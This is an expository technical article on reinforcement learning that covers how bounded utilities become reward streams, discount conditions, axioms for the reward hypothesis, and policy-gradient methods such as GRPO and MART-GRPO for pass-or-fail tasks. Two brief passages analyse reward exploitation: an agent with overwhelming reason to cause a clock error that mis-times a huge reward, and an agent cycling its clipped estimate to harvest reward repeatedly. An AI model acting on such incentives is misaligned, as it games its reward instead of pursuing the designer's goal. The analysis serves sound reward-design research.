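The paper's example is a number x that starts at 100. At each step a controller halves x, and random noise then moves it by up to 0.1 either way. The goal is for x to settle between −1 and 1 without first dropping below −1. x gets there in 7 steps. With γ = 0.99, W begins at 100 × (1 − 0.99^7), or about 6.8, and falls by at least 0.94 per step until x arrives. Dividing 6.8 by 0.94 gives a bound of just over 7 steps, close to the actual 7.

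The theorem requires a single finite limit on the policy's expected time to reach the goal from every relevant state. Reaching the goal with probability 1 is not enough. The earlier plan of betting on fair coin flips until $1 ahead is certain to succeed but takes infinitely long on average, so no certificate of this kind exists for it.

This design requires the programmer to know which states the policy will never leave. Abate and colleagues give another design that needs only a description of the task. It rewards progress, penalizes delay, and applies a discount only at steps with a reward or penalty. Both designs also cover more complicated tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two places while always avoiding a third.

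Abate and colleagues tested the designs in a maze on a 20-by-20 grid, where each attempted move had a one-third chance of slipping sideways. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that succeeds with probability 1 to one that doesn't. The certificates passed for all eight policies of the first kind and failed for all eight of the second, including one with an 83% chance of success. A separate program that calculates success probabilities confirmed the results. The maze allowed exact solutions for the value functions. They leave larger and continuous problems, where a neural network would have to approximate these functions, for future work.

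## Turning a bounded utility into a stream of rewards

Most reinforcement learning algorithms take a reward at every step and search for the policy with the highest expected discounted total. A designer whose goal is a bounded utility on complete histories therefore has to translate that utility into rewards.

Bounded rewards can always be converted into a bounded utility by discounting them. If every reward lies between −C and C and the discount factor γ is below 1, the discounted total is a utility function whose absolute value never exceeds Cγ/(1 − γ). Converting a utility into rewards is harder. Some goals can't be expressed as rewards, and a utility that never exceeds 1 can require rewards in the millions.

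### Paying for changes in the estimate

Armstrong describes a general method in *Utility versus Reward function*, a forum post from 2018. The designer chooses any policy as a base policy and calculates the value estimate M_t on the supposition that the agent will follow the base policy from then on. The agent is free to do something else. At each step it receives the change in this estimate, divided by the discount weight for that step:

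R_t = (M_t − M_{t−1}) / γ^t.

The learning algorithm multiplies R_t by γ^t, which cancels the division. The discounted total after n steps is then

(M_1 − M_0) + (M_2 − M_1) + … + (M_n − M_{n−1}) = M_n − M_0.

If M_n approaches the actual utility U, the total reward over the whole history is U − M_0. Since M_0 is the same whatever the agent does, the policy that maximizes expected total reward also maximizes expected utility.

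The laboratory robot from the first example starts at M_0 = 0.65 if the base policy always uses the fast reading method. With γ = 0.9, a clean thaw gives a reward of 0.10/0.9, or about 0.11, and a successful reading then gives a reward of 0.25/0.81, or about 0.31. The discounted total is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, which equals 1 − 0.65.

While the agent follows the base policy, its rewards average zero, because M_t is a martingale. When it takes a different action, its average reward is that action's advantage divided by γ^t, which is positive only if the action does better than the base policy. For example, using the slow method on a clean sample has an advantage of 0.15, so its average reward is 0.15/0.81, or about 0.19.

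If a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the final estimate is the utility itself, so the method works for any base policy. Armstrong cautions that the equivalence requires exact expectations, which only a logically omniscient agent could calculate. Because the estimates cancel, this requirement seems stricter than necessary. If the program uses 0.80 instead of 0.75 as its estimate after a clean thaw, then in discounted terms the reward for the thaw is 0.05 too high and the reward for the reading is 0.05 too low. Any estimates work as long as the program uses the same number both times and the sequence ends at U.

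### Goals that disappear or reverse

In a task without an end, M_t may never approach U. Armstrong gives an example with two actions, a and b. Utility is 1 if the agent chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the base policy always chooses b, M_t is 0 after every history, because the base policy would choose b next, and so every reward is 0. An agent that chooses a forever achieves a utility of 1 but collects the same total reward, 0, as an agent that chooses b immediately.

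Lévy's zero–one law does not rule this out, because it holds only under the base policy, which is used to compute the estimate and gives probability 0 to the history in which the agent always chooses a.

The rewards can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose there is no discounting, the earlier button is worth 1 − 1/t when pressed at step t, and the base policy presses at the next opportunity. After t steps of waiting, M_t is 1 − 1/(t + 1), so waiting at step t earns a reward of 1/(t(t + 1)). Pressing earns 0, because the base policy would have pressed at that step too. An agent that presses at step 100 has collected 0.99, which matches its utility. An agent that waits forever has a utility of 0 but collects 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1, the highest total possible.

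To exclude such cases, Armstrong assumes that the utility "asymptotically ignores the future". This means that after any history of t steps, the expected utilities of any two policies differ by less than f(t), where f is a function that shrinks to zero as t grows. This assumption ensures that the goal survives. If the agent follows a policy π, its expected discounted total over the first n steps is the average of M_n under π, minus M_0. M_n is calculated as if the agent switches to the base policy after step n, and by assumption this switch changes the expected utility by less than f(n). The expected total is therefore within f(n) of E_π[U] − M_0, where E_π is the average under π, and the gap shrinks to zero as n grows.

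If the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility meets this condition, since events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility. Some discontinuous utilities also meet it, because the condition concerns only what the agent believes its choices can change. For example, an agent might want a distant star to flare infinitely often. No finite number of observations can show whether it will, but the agent can't affect the star, so all its policies have the same expected utility.

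The condition is also not strictly necessary. In the example with a and b, suppose the base policy always chooses a and there is no discounting. M_t stays at 1 until the agent chooses b and then drops to 0, so the agent receives a single penalty of 1 for its first b, which expresses the goal perfectly. But with γ = 0.9, the penalty has to be 1/0.9^t, which is about 38,000 at step 100.

### Small goals, enormous rewards

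The same growth can occur when the goal is continuous and the translation is exact. Suppose an agent looks after a lighthouse, and let x_t be 1 if it lights the lamp on night t and 0 otherwise. Its utility is

U = (1 − β)(x_1 + βx_2 + β²x_3 + …),

with β = 0.99. The factor of 1 − β makes the highest possible utility exactly 1. Suppose the learning algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.9 and the base policy never lights the lamp. M_t is then the utility from the nights already lit, and lighting the lamp on night t pays

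R_t = 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) / 0.9^t = 1.1^t / 99.

| Night | Utility of lighting the lamp | Discount weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.0061 | 0.0052 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.000027 | 139 |
| 200 | 0.0014 | 0.0000000007 | 1.9 million |

Night 200 counts less toward the goal than night 1, but its reward is larger. The algorithm's discount weights shrink by 10% a night while the goal's weights shrink by only 1%, so the rewards must grow to offset the difference.

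Armstrong uses the same kind of utility to show that a bounded goal can require unbounded rewards. By the post's formula, the value still to come exceeds (β/γ)^(t+1), which grows when β > γ. The post mistakenly gives the condition for growth as β < γ.

In theory the growth is harmless, because the discounted total never exceeds 1. But this holds only if each reward is given the right weight. If a clock error caused the program to give the reward for night 200 on night 1, the agent would gain about 1.7 million in discounted terms, compared with at most 1 for lighting the lamp every night forever. An agent that could cause such an error would have an overwhelming reason to do so.

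For some goals, the rewards eventually grow under every discount factor below 1. In another of Armstrong's examples, acting at step t adds 1/t² to the utility, so the total can't exceed about 1.64. The reward for acting at step t is 1/(t²γ^t). With γ = 0.99, this reward falls until step 199 and then rises. It is still only 0.02 at step 1,000, so a programmer who tested only the first few hundred steps would see nothing wrong, but by step 2,000 it reaches 134.

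### The exact condition

Whether bounded rewards exist depends on how quickly the future stops mattering. Let δ_t be the largest possible difference in utility between two complete histories that share their first t steps. If δ_t is 0.2, nothing that happens after step t can change the utility by more than 0.2. For a continuous utility with finitely many actions and observations, δ_t shrinks to zero. Bounded rewards require it to shrink at least as fast as the discount weights:

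Suppose the discount factor γ is below 1. Then there are bounded rewards whose discounted total equals U plus a constant on every history if and only if there is a number K such that δ_t ≤ Kγ^t for every t.

Suppose first that such rewards exist and lie between −C and C. Take two histories that share their first t steps. Their rewards are the same on those steps, because a reward depends only on the history so far. At each later step s, the two rewards differ by at most 2C, which has a discounted value of 2Cγ^s. The utilities therefore differ by at most

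2C(γ^(t+1) + γ^(t+2) + …) = [2Cγ/(1 − γ)] × γ^t,

so the condition holds with K = 2Cγ/(1 − γ).

Conversely, suppose δ_t ≤ Kγ^t for every t, and use Armstrong's rewards with any base policy. M_{t−1} and M_t are both averages of the utilities of histories that share the same first t − 1 steps, so they differ by at most δ_{t−1}. Hence

|R_t| ≤ δ_{t−1}/γ^t ≤ Kγ^(t−1)/γ^t = K/γ,

and the rewards are bounded. M_t is also within δ_t of the actual utility, so it converges to U on every history, and the discounted total is U − M_0.

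Therefore, if Armstrong's rewards grow without limit for some base policy, no such K exists, and every other exact translation at the same discount factor is also unbounded.

| Goal | δ_t | Discount factors below 1 that allow bounded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Light the lamp, β = 0.99 | 0.99^t | 0.99 or more |
| Act at step t for 1/t² | about 1/t | none |
| Never choose b | 1 | none |
| Any bounded goal settled by step 200 | 0 from step 200 | all |

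The last row needs a qualification, because a bounded reward can still be huge. If a goal worth 1 remains open until step 200 and γ is 0.9, the final reward may have to be as large as 1/0.9^200, or about 1.4 billion.

The condition is strict because it requires a match on every history. A rougher match might be enough for an agent with particular beliefs to behave correctly. But two utility functions that rank all lotteries over histories the same way can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, so a designer who wants the rewards to be right for every such lottery has little room to relax the condition.

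### Rewards without a discount

If the designer doesn't discount, the reward at time t is M_t − M_{t−1}. For a utility between 0 and 1, no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the running total stays between −1 and 1. However, the sum of the rewards' absolute values can be infinite.

Suppose an agent's estimate starts at 0.5. At step t, a fair coin moves it up or down by 1/(4t), and it stops permanently as soon as the next move could take it below 0 or above 1. The utility is the value the estimate settles on. A version of the maximal inequality for squared distances implies that the estimate stops with probability at most 0.54. If it never stops, the absolute rewards add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + …, which is infinite. The variance budget allows this because it limits only the sum of the squared moves, which is about 0.10 here.

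In such a history, the gains and the losses each add up to infinity, and the total is finite only because they cancel as they arrive. If a trainer overstated every gain by 1%, the error in the total would grow without limit, but very slowly. After a million steps, the absolute values of the rewards add up to only about 3.6, and the error to about 0.02.

A goal that settles quickly doesn't have this problem. If δ_t ≤ Kγ^t for some γ below 1, the sizes of the changes in the estimate add up to at most K/(1 − γ), whether or not the designer discounts the rewards.

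### Matching the discount to the goal

The simplest remedy for the lighthouse is to raise the algorithm's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99. The reward for every lit night is then 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, forever. This also lengthens the planning horizon, which a programmer may have chosen 0.9 to keep short. The delay at which a reward counts for less than 1% of an immediate one rises from 44 steps to 459.

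A goal with weights of 1/t² needs discount weights of a different shape. Wyeth and Hutter allow any non-negative weights with a finite sum, so a designer could use 1/t² as the discount weight and give a reward of 1 for every action that counts. The learning algorithm would then have to track the step number. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI avoids the problem by maximising utility directly.

A long-run average of bounded rewards can express "never choose b", but a sum with summable weights cannot, because a late b matters as much as an early one. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 at each step until the agent first chooses b and 0 from then on. The average reward per step approaches 1 if the agent never chooses b and 0 otherwise, which is Armstrong's utility. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that every goal written in temporal logic, a formal language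 for statements such as "always" and "eventually", can be translated into average rewards in a way that preserves the optimal policies. The program that gives the rewards needs only a finite memory, which in this example records whether the agent has chosen b yet.

The paper also shows that an agent can find the optimal policies in the limit by approximately solving a series of discounted problems. Any single discounted problem gives only an approximation. For example, with γ = 0.999 and the discounted total scaled to a maximum of 1, an agent that first chooses b at step 1,000 scores 0.63 despite completely failing the original goal.

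### Cutting off the distant future

A designer can also ignore everything after some step H. For the lighthouse, events after night 459 can change the utility by at most 0.01, so an agent that maximises the utility of the first 459 nights loses at most 0.01 compared with the best policy. The task now has an end, so the designer can drop the discount and give rewards of at most 0.01 a night. If the algorithm requires γ = 0.9, the cut-off still limits the rewards, but the last one is about 10^17.

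Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, use this kind of cut-off to prove that agents can learn a very wide class of goals, those for which δ_t shrinks to zero, however slowly. These goals are PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct"), which means that some algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, using a number of trials that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence and the numbers of states and actions. For a given accuracy, they choose H so that later events hardly matter, which turns the goal into an ordinary task with H steps.

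So a goal with weights of 1/t² is learnable even though no fixed discount factor gives it bounded rewards. However, Yang and colleagues do not guarantee that the number of trials will be practical, and a goal that settles slowly needs a distant cut-off. With weights of 1/t², an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 100 steps and an accuracy of 0.0001 takes about 10,000. For the same improvement, the lighthouse agent needs only twice as many nights, about 917 in total.

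The same researchers had already proved that temporal-logic goals over infinite histories are not PAC-learnable in general. An agent may still learn them in the limit, meaning that its policy approaches the best one, but nobody can say in advance how many trials it will need to get close.

A cut-off also leaves the agent with no reason to act afterwards. The lighthouse agent is indifferent to the lamp from night 460 onwards, which may endanger passing ships if the designer chose β = 0.99 for convenience.

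### Paying once, at the end

If a task is certain to end, the designer can set every reward to zero until the end and then give a reward of U. Without discounting, this final reward and the sum of the absolute rewards have the same bound as the utility. The agent gets no feedback until the end, so it has to work out which of its actions helped.

If the task always has the same length, discounting multiplies every possible reward by the same factor and doesn't change the goal. If the agent can affect the length, discounting does change the goal. Suppose a robot can finish at step 10 with a utility of 0.5 or at step 20 with a utility of 1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are 0.17 and 0.12, so the robot finishes at step 10, even though its utility is lower. Dividing the reward by γ^t would correct this, but it would also bring back the growth.

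### How clipping changes the goal

Another way to control large rewards is to clip them, which means replacing every reward above a limit with the limit itself. In the lighthouse example with γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.98 on night 48 and 1.08 on night 49, so with a limit of 1, clipping begins on night 49.

Before clipping, the first 48 nights contribute 0.38 of the utility and all later nights contribute 0.62. After clipping, each later night gives a reward of 1, and the discounted sum of these rewards is only 0.9^49 + 0.9^50 + …, or about 0.057. The highest possible total falls from 1 to 0.44, and the later nights' share of it falls from 62% to 13%.

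This can reverse a decision. Suppose the lamp will fail for good after night 48 unless the agent spends the first 20 nights repairing it in the dark.

| Choice | Utility | Discounted total after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Repair first, then light the lamp forever | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Light the lamp until it fails | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The repair more than doubles the agent's utility under the original goal, but an agent that maximises the clipped rewards lets the lamp fail. Clipping still distorts this goal less than a constant nightly reward at γ = 0.9 would, because the later nights would then contribute only 0.6% of the total.

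Clipping also breaks the cancellation that the construction depends on. Without clipping or a discount, the rewards along any path that starts and ends at the same estimate sum to zero. Suppose there is still no discount, but the program clips rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1. An agent could raise its estimate from 0.3 to 0.8 in five steps, collecting 0.1 each time, and then drop back to 0.3 in one step. The last change is −0.5, but the agent receives a reward of only −0.1, so its total is 0.4. If it can start again, it can repeat this indefinitely.

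### Axioms for rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what someone's preferences must be like for this reward hypothesis to hold. They start from a ranking of lotteries over finite histories and assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms:

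- Completeness: the ranking compares every pair of lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The continuity axiom concerns probabilities. It is unrelated to continuous utility, which concerns events in the far future.

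These axioms give every finite history a utility u. Bowling and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is then trivially true, because the reward for each step can be the utility of the history after that step minus the utility of the history before it. This is Armstrong's undiscounted construction with u in place of the value estimate. But such a reward may depend on the entire past, so the program that calculates it may need to remember all of it.

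Reinforcement learning usually works with Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest action and observation. To obtain them, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let s be a single action and observation, and let s·h be the history that begins with s and continues with h. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(s·g) − u(s·h) = γ(s)[u(g) − u(h)]

for all histories g and h, where γ(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on s. In other words, putting the same step in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If h is the empty history and has utility 0, the equation becomes

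u(s·g) = u(s) + γ(s)u(g).

So u(s) is the reward for the step, and γ(s) is the discount on everything after it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a representation of this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms.

With finitely many actions and observations, a Markov reward takes only finitely many values, so it is bounded. The growing rewards in the lighthouse example are not Markov, because they depend on the number of the night. The preferences also determine the discount. The lighthouse goal satisfies the fifth axiom only with γ(s) = 0.99 at every step, so a programmer who imposes 0.9 contradicts the goal.

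The goal with weights of 1/t² fails the axiom. If the agent acts only at step 1, the utility is 1. Adding an idle step at the front moves the action to step 2 and lowers the utility to 1/4. If the agent instead acts only at step 2, the idle step lowers the utility from 1/4 to 1/9. The idle step multiplies the utility by 1/4 in the first case and by 4/9 in the second, so no single γ(s) fits it.

The goal "never choose b" satisfies all five axioms, but no fixed discount factor below 1 can express it with bounded rewards. Suppose instead that the agent receives 0 for a and −1 for b, with γ(a) = 1 and γ(b) = 0. Choosing a leaves future rewards at full weight, while the first b gives them zero weight. A discount that varies with the agent's action can therefore express the goal that vanished under Armstrong's base policy.

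Whether this goal is allowed depends on the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, assume that the past never affects how an agent should rank two possible futures. Each step then has a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows. The multiplier can exceed 1 but can't be 0, which rules out a goal for which nothing matters after the first b. A stronger assumption, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards. If only the starting and final states matter, the utility is the change in some "potential" between them, as Armstrong's undiscounted total is the change in the value estimate.

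Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, rejects the goal for another reason. One of his seven axioms, horizon continuity, requires that the value of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approach the value of never switching as n grows. The goal violates this axiom because choosing a for n steps and then b is worth 0 for every n, while choosing a forever is worth 1. Bowling and colleagues can accept the goal because they rank only finite histories directly, and prefer one policy to another if its histories are at least as good from some length onwards.

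Pitis also argues that a fixed discount factor is too restrictive for goals that seem reasonable. He imagines someone who will walk along a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four plans that involve jumping. If the discount factor is fixed and the paths are the only states, the utilities of the high path and the four plans imply that the low path is worse than the middle one.

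Pitis's axioms instead allow the discount to depend on the state and action and even to exceed 1 at times, as long as the distant future eventually loses its weight. Some histories may then have unlimited total reward, but they have probability zero, so the expected utility still exists. As with the integrable bettor, the protection comes from a finite expectation rather than a bound on every outcome. Pitis also shows that a fixed discount factor can reproduce the value of the best policy, although it may misstate the values of worse ones.

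### Relaxing the axioms

Many goals violate the fifth axiom because they depend on the past. For example, if an agent has to keep its total earnings within a certain range, whether it should earn more depends on how much it has already earned. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) handles such goals by adding the running total, or "stock", to the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets preferences depend on the full history and finds conditions under which an agent can still evaluate its plans one step at a time.

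Without the continuity axiom, a single number may not be enough. Someone who would accept no extra risk to human life for any gain in speed has no break-even point between the two. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which preferences require a reward with two components, where the second matters only if the first is tied. It also shows that optimal policies keep many of the useful properties they have with ordinary rewards. No discount factor or scaling can turn such a goal into a bounded stream of single numbers.

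*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to an agent's own random choices. An agent can then have consistent preferences and still value randomness in its actions, which many learning algorithms reward with a bonus.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the five axioms settle the reward hypothesis for the kind of goal-directed behaviour the hypothesis was meant to describe, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind.

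Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing in isolation and gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole reward function represents. By this standard, giving the lighthouse agent 0.0101 a night with γ = 0.99 means the same as giving it 1.9 million on night 200 with γ = 0.9. But they also distinguish what a reward can express from how easy it is to compute with, and the two schemes are very different for a learning algorithm that has to estimate these numbers from experience.

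## Training models on tasks they pass or fail

Developers train many language models and robots on tasks that end in a pass or a fail. A program might compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or a simulator might check whether a robot has lifted a pot. The utility is 1 or 0, and the developer can give it as a single undiscounted reward at the end, which avoids the growth that comes from dividing by γ^t. But the training algorithm turns the reward into other numbers before it adjusts the model, and some of those can grow without limit. This can happen when the algorithm divides by the spread of a group's results, divides by the probability of a rare action, or scores answers in log-odds.

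### Policy gradients

A neural network calculates the policy from many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a language model, the history is the prompt and the text generated so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Let J be the model's probability of success. The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J changes as each parameter changes, so moving the parameters a small step in the direction of ∇J raises J.

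J is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all possible attempts y, where π(y) is the probability that the model produces y, and R(y) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. There are far too many attempts to list. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain the standard solution, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992. It multiplies and divides each term by π(y):

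∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇π(y)/π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

The last expression is an average over the model's own attempts, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the score of the attempt y, and it equals the sum of the scores of its actions.

Suppose the laboratory robot has a clean sample and can read it with the slow method, which works with probability 0.90, or the fast one, which works with probability 0.75. A parameter θ sets the probability of choosing the slow method to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is then 1 − p for choosing slow and −p for choosing fast. At p = 0.5, successes with the slow method contribute 0.45 × 0.5 to the average and successes with the fast method contribute 0.375 × (−0.5), for a total of 0.0375. Differentiating J directly gives the same result. J rises by 0.15 per unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) = 0.25 per unit of θ, so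 J rises by 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 per unit of θ.

Only successes contribute to this estimate, so a model that never succeeds can't learn from it. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the algorithm avoids this problem.

### Finite values without a discount

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, note that most proofs about policy gradients assume a discount factor below 1, while much recent work on language models uses no discount. Without one, rewards at every step could add up to infinity, but if the only reward is a finite one at the end, the total stays finite however long the attempt lasts.

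The value can still jump when the policy changes slightly. In an example from Lee and Ryu, an agent gets a reward of 0 each step it stays where it is and −1 when it leaves. If it never leaves, the value is 0. If it has any positive probability of leaving at each step, it will eventually leave, so the value is −1. A policy gradient can't find the better policy, because the value is the same for every positive probability of leaving.

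Lee and Ryu prove that such jumps occur only at policies that give some action probability zero. A network with the usual softmax output gives every action a positive probability, so training can approach these policies but never reach them. If no reward is negative, policies that keep every probability positive can still get arbitrarily close to the best value.

A language model's pass rate can jump in a similar way. Suppose a model has already worked out the right answer and passes if it ever stops writing. If it stops with probability ε after each token, it passes with probability 1 for every positive ε but never passes when ε is zero. A length limit makes the change continuous but still steep. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the model almost always passes if ε is 0.001, but only about 10% of the time if ε is 0.00001.

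### Comparing attempts in a group

Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability-weighted average of the actions' scores is zero. A trainer can therefore subtract a fixed number, called a baseline, from the reward without changing the average gradient. Failures then carry information too, and a good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. For the laboratory robot, subtracting the success probability of 0.825 cuts the variance of a single-attempt estimate from 0.205 to 0.035.

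A trainer can use a second neural network, called a critic, to predict the reward and serve as the baseline, but *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* warns that this can add substantial computing costs for language models. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model attempt the same task m times instead. Attempt i gets a group advantage of

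A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a group advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The trainer multiplies the score of every action in an attempt by that attempt's group advantage, so good and bad actions in the same attempt get the same feedback. The advantage of a single action, by contrast, measures how much that action changes the expected utility.

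### Two martingales in every attempt

M_t, the chance of success given the history h_t, is a martingale while the model follows its policy. Zhao and colleagues combine it with a second martingale, the running total of the scores. The score Z_t of the action that follows h_t averages zero given h_t, so the running total has no drift.

The gradient is the expected sum of the products of the two martingales' increments:

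∇J = Σ E[Z_t (M_{t+1} − M_t)].

The derivation starts from REINFORCE, where ∇J is the sum of E[U Z_t] over all steps and U is the final result. We can replace U with M_{t+1}, its expected value given h_{t+1}, because h_{t+1} determines Z_t. We can also subtract E[M_t Z_t], which is zero because Z_t averages zero given h_t. This gives ∇J as the sum of E[(M_{t+1} − M_t) Z_t] over all steps.

For the laboratory robot at p = 0.5, the slow method has an advantage of 0.075 and a score of 0.5, and the fast method has an advantage of −0.075 and a score of −0.5. Multiplying advantage by score gives 0.0375 for both methods, which is the gradient found above.

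GRPO ignores how each action changes the chance of success. In a failed attempt, it penalises a robot as much for trying to pick up a dropped hammer as for dropping it.

### When the penalty can stop early

Zhao and colleagues work out when a trainer can stop penalising a failed attempt partway through while still giving full credit to successes. The cut-off must be a stopping time, so it can't depend on later steps. The remaining credit, which is the expected sum of the later products Z_t(M_{t+1} − M_t) given the history up to the cut-off, must also be zero. When both conditions hold, the shortened feedback has the same average as full GRPO feedback and no more variance.

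The simplest case is an attempt that can no longer succeed. M_t is then 0 and stays there whatever the agent does. By the optional stopping theorem, the scores of the later actions average zero, so the trainer removes only noise by ignoring them.

Removing the later penalties can bias training if success is still possible. Suppose the last action alone decides the result, the model gets it right half the time, and the baseline is 0.5. A right action contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the gradient estimate, and a wrong one contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every attempt gives the exact gradient. If the trainer ignores the last action of failed attempts, half of the attempts contribute nothing, and the average falls to 0.125.

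Choosing a cut-off point after looking ahead at the action causes a different bias, even if each cut-off point would be harmless when fixed in advance. Suppose a fair coin decides the result and the last action, a or b, makes no difference. A trainer could safely ignore the last action in every failed attempt. But if the trainer ignores it only when it was a, failures count against b but not a. The model then learns to choose a more often, although a is no better than b.

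### Robots that drop things

Zhao and colleagues turn this idea into a training method called MART-GRPO. A vision-language model processes the full video of each failed attempt and finds the last visible error from which the robot did not recover. The trainer keeps the penalty up to that point and drops it afterwards. In 92% of test videos, the model's cut-off point was within one action block of the human label.

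They tested the method on seven simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Both methods started from the same trained policies and made 40 updates, each using 64 groups of eight attempts. They then ran 256 test episodes per task, half from starting conditions not used in training.

| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | MART-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tasks | 40.7% | 65.0% | 68.6% |
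| Average, new starting conditions only | – | 62.3% | 68.3% |
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 30.5% | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| Handing over a block | 21.1% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| Placing a container on a plate | 87.1% | 93.8% | 91.8% |

Success rose on six tasks and fell slightly on the container task. The average gain was 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points for this number of episodes, not counting variation between training runs.

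Some of the gain may come from weaker penalties. In the hammer and handover tasks, MART-GRPO removed half to two thirds of the total penalty. Shrinking every penalty by the same proportion instead raised success to 77.7% and 40.6%, achieving at least half of MART-GRPO's improvement over GRPO. Cutting off penalties at random points gave 71.9% and 41.4%. MART-GRPO did better than both, but its lead of three to four points over uniform shrinking is no larger than the sampling error on a single task.

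The method also departs from the theorem because the vision-language model sees the whole video, so its cut-off is not a stopping time, and because a visible error does not guarantee that the remaining credit is zero. Zhao and colleagues bound the resulting bias and propose a way to compare the method with one that sees only the past. It remains an open question how well visible errors track the remaining credit as the robot improves. The theorem also concerns the average GRPO update before clipping, a step that limits how far the policy moves. That average can differ from ∇J because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

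### One success among many failures

Suppose one of m attempts succeeds. The average reward is 1/m, and the standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m. The success therefore gets a group advantage of

(1 − 1/m) / (√(m − 1)/m) = √(m − 1).

The largest possible advantage is 2.6 for a group of 8, 3.9 for 16 and 7.9 for 64, and it grows without limit as groups get larger. Some programs, including those used in the robot experiments, use the sample standard deviation, which gives slightly smaller values. For a large group with success rate p, *SPPO* (2026) derives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure, so a success at a task that the model passes once in 10,000 attempts gets an advantage of about 100.

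When only one attempt in a group succeeds, most of its advantage comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that without this division, the advantage would be about three times smaller in a group of 8 and up to about ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128.

The group's total update doesn't grow in the same way. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that it equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average score of the successes and that of the failures. For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and with one success in 64 attempts it is 0.12. The lone success has a large advantage but makes up only 1/64 of the average.

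If every attempt in a group gets the same result, the model learns nothing from that group. For m attempts that each succeed with probability p, this happens with probability p^m + (1 − p)^m, which is 66% when m is 8 and p is 0.05. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would have identical results on a collection of about 216,000 maths problems. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more. The robot experiments also used only groups with both successes and failures.

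### What the division changes

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the goal. If a task has success rate p, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)), and Davis and Recht show that GRPO then climbs the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Other ways of weighting successes lead to other goals:

| Training method | Quantity it raises | Range | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.01 |
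|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division (REINFORCE) | p | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Divide by standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 0 to π | 2 | 10 |
| Average over successes only | log p | no lower limit | 2 | 100 |
| Divide by variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | no limits | 4 | 101 |

GRPO's quantity is bounded, but its slope grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. With a single task, the training goal would be the same under every row, because each quantity rises with p. The choice of quantity matters when tasks compete. Suppose an update would raise the success rate on one problem from 50% to 60% and lower it on another from 5% to 1%. The average success rate would rise from 27.5% to 30.5%, but the sum of GRPO's quantity over the two problems would fall by 0.05.

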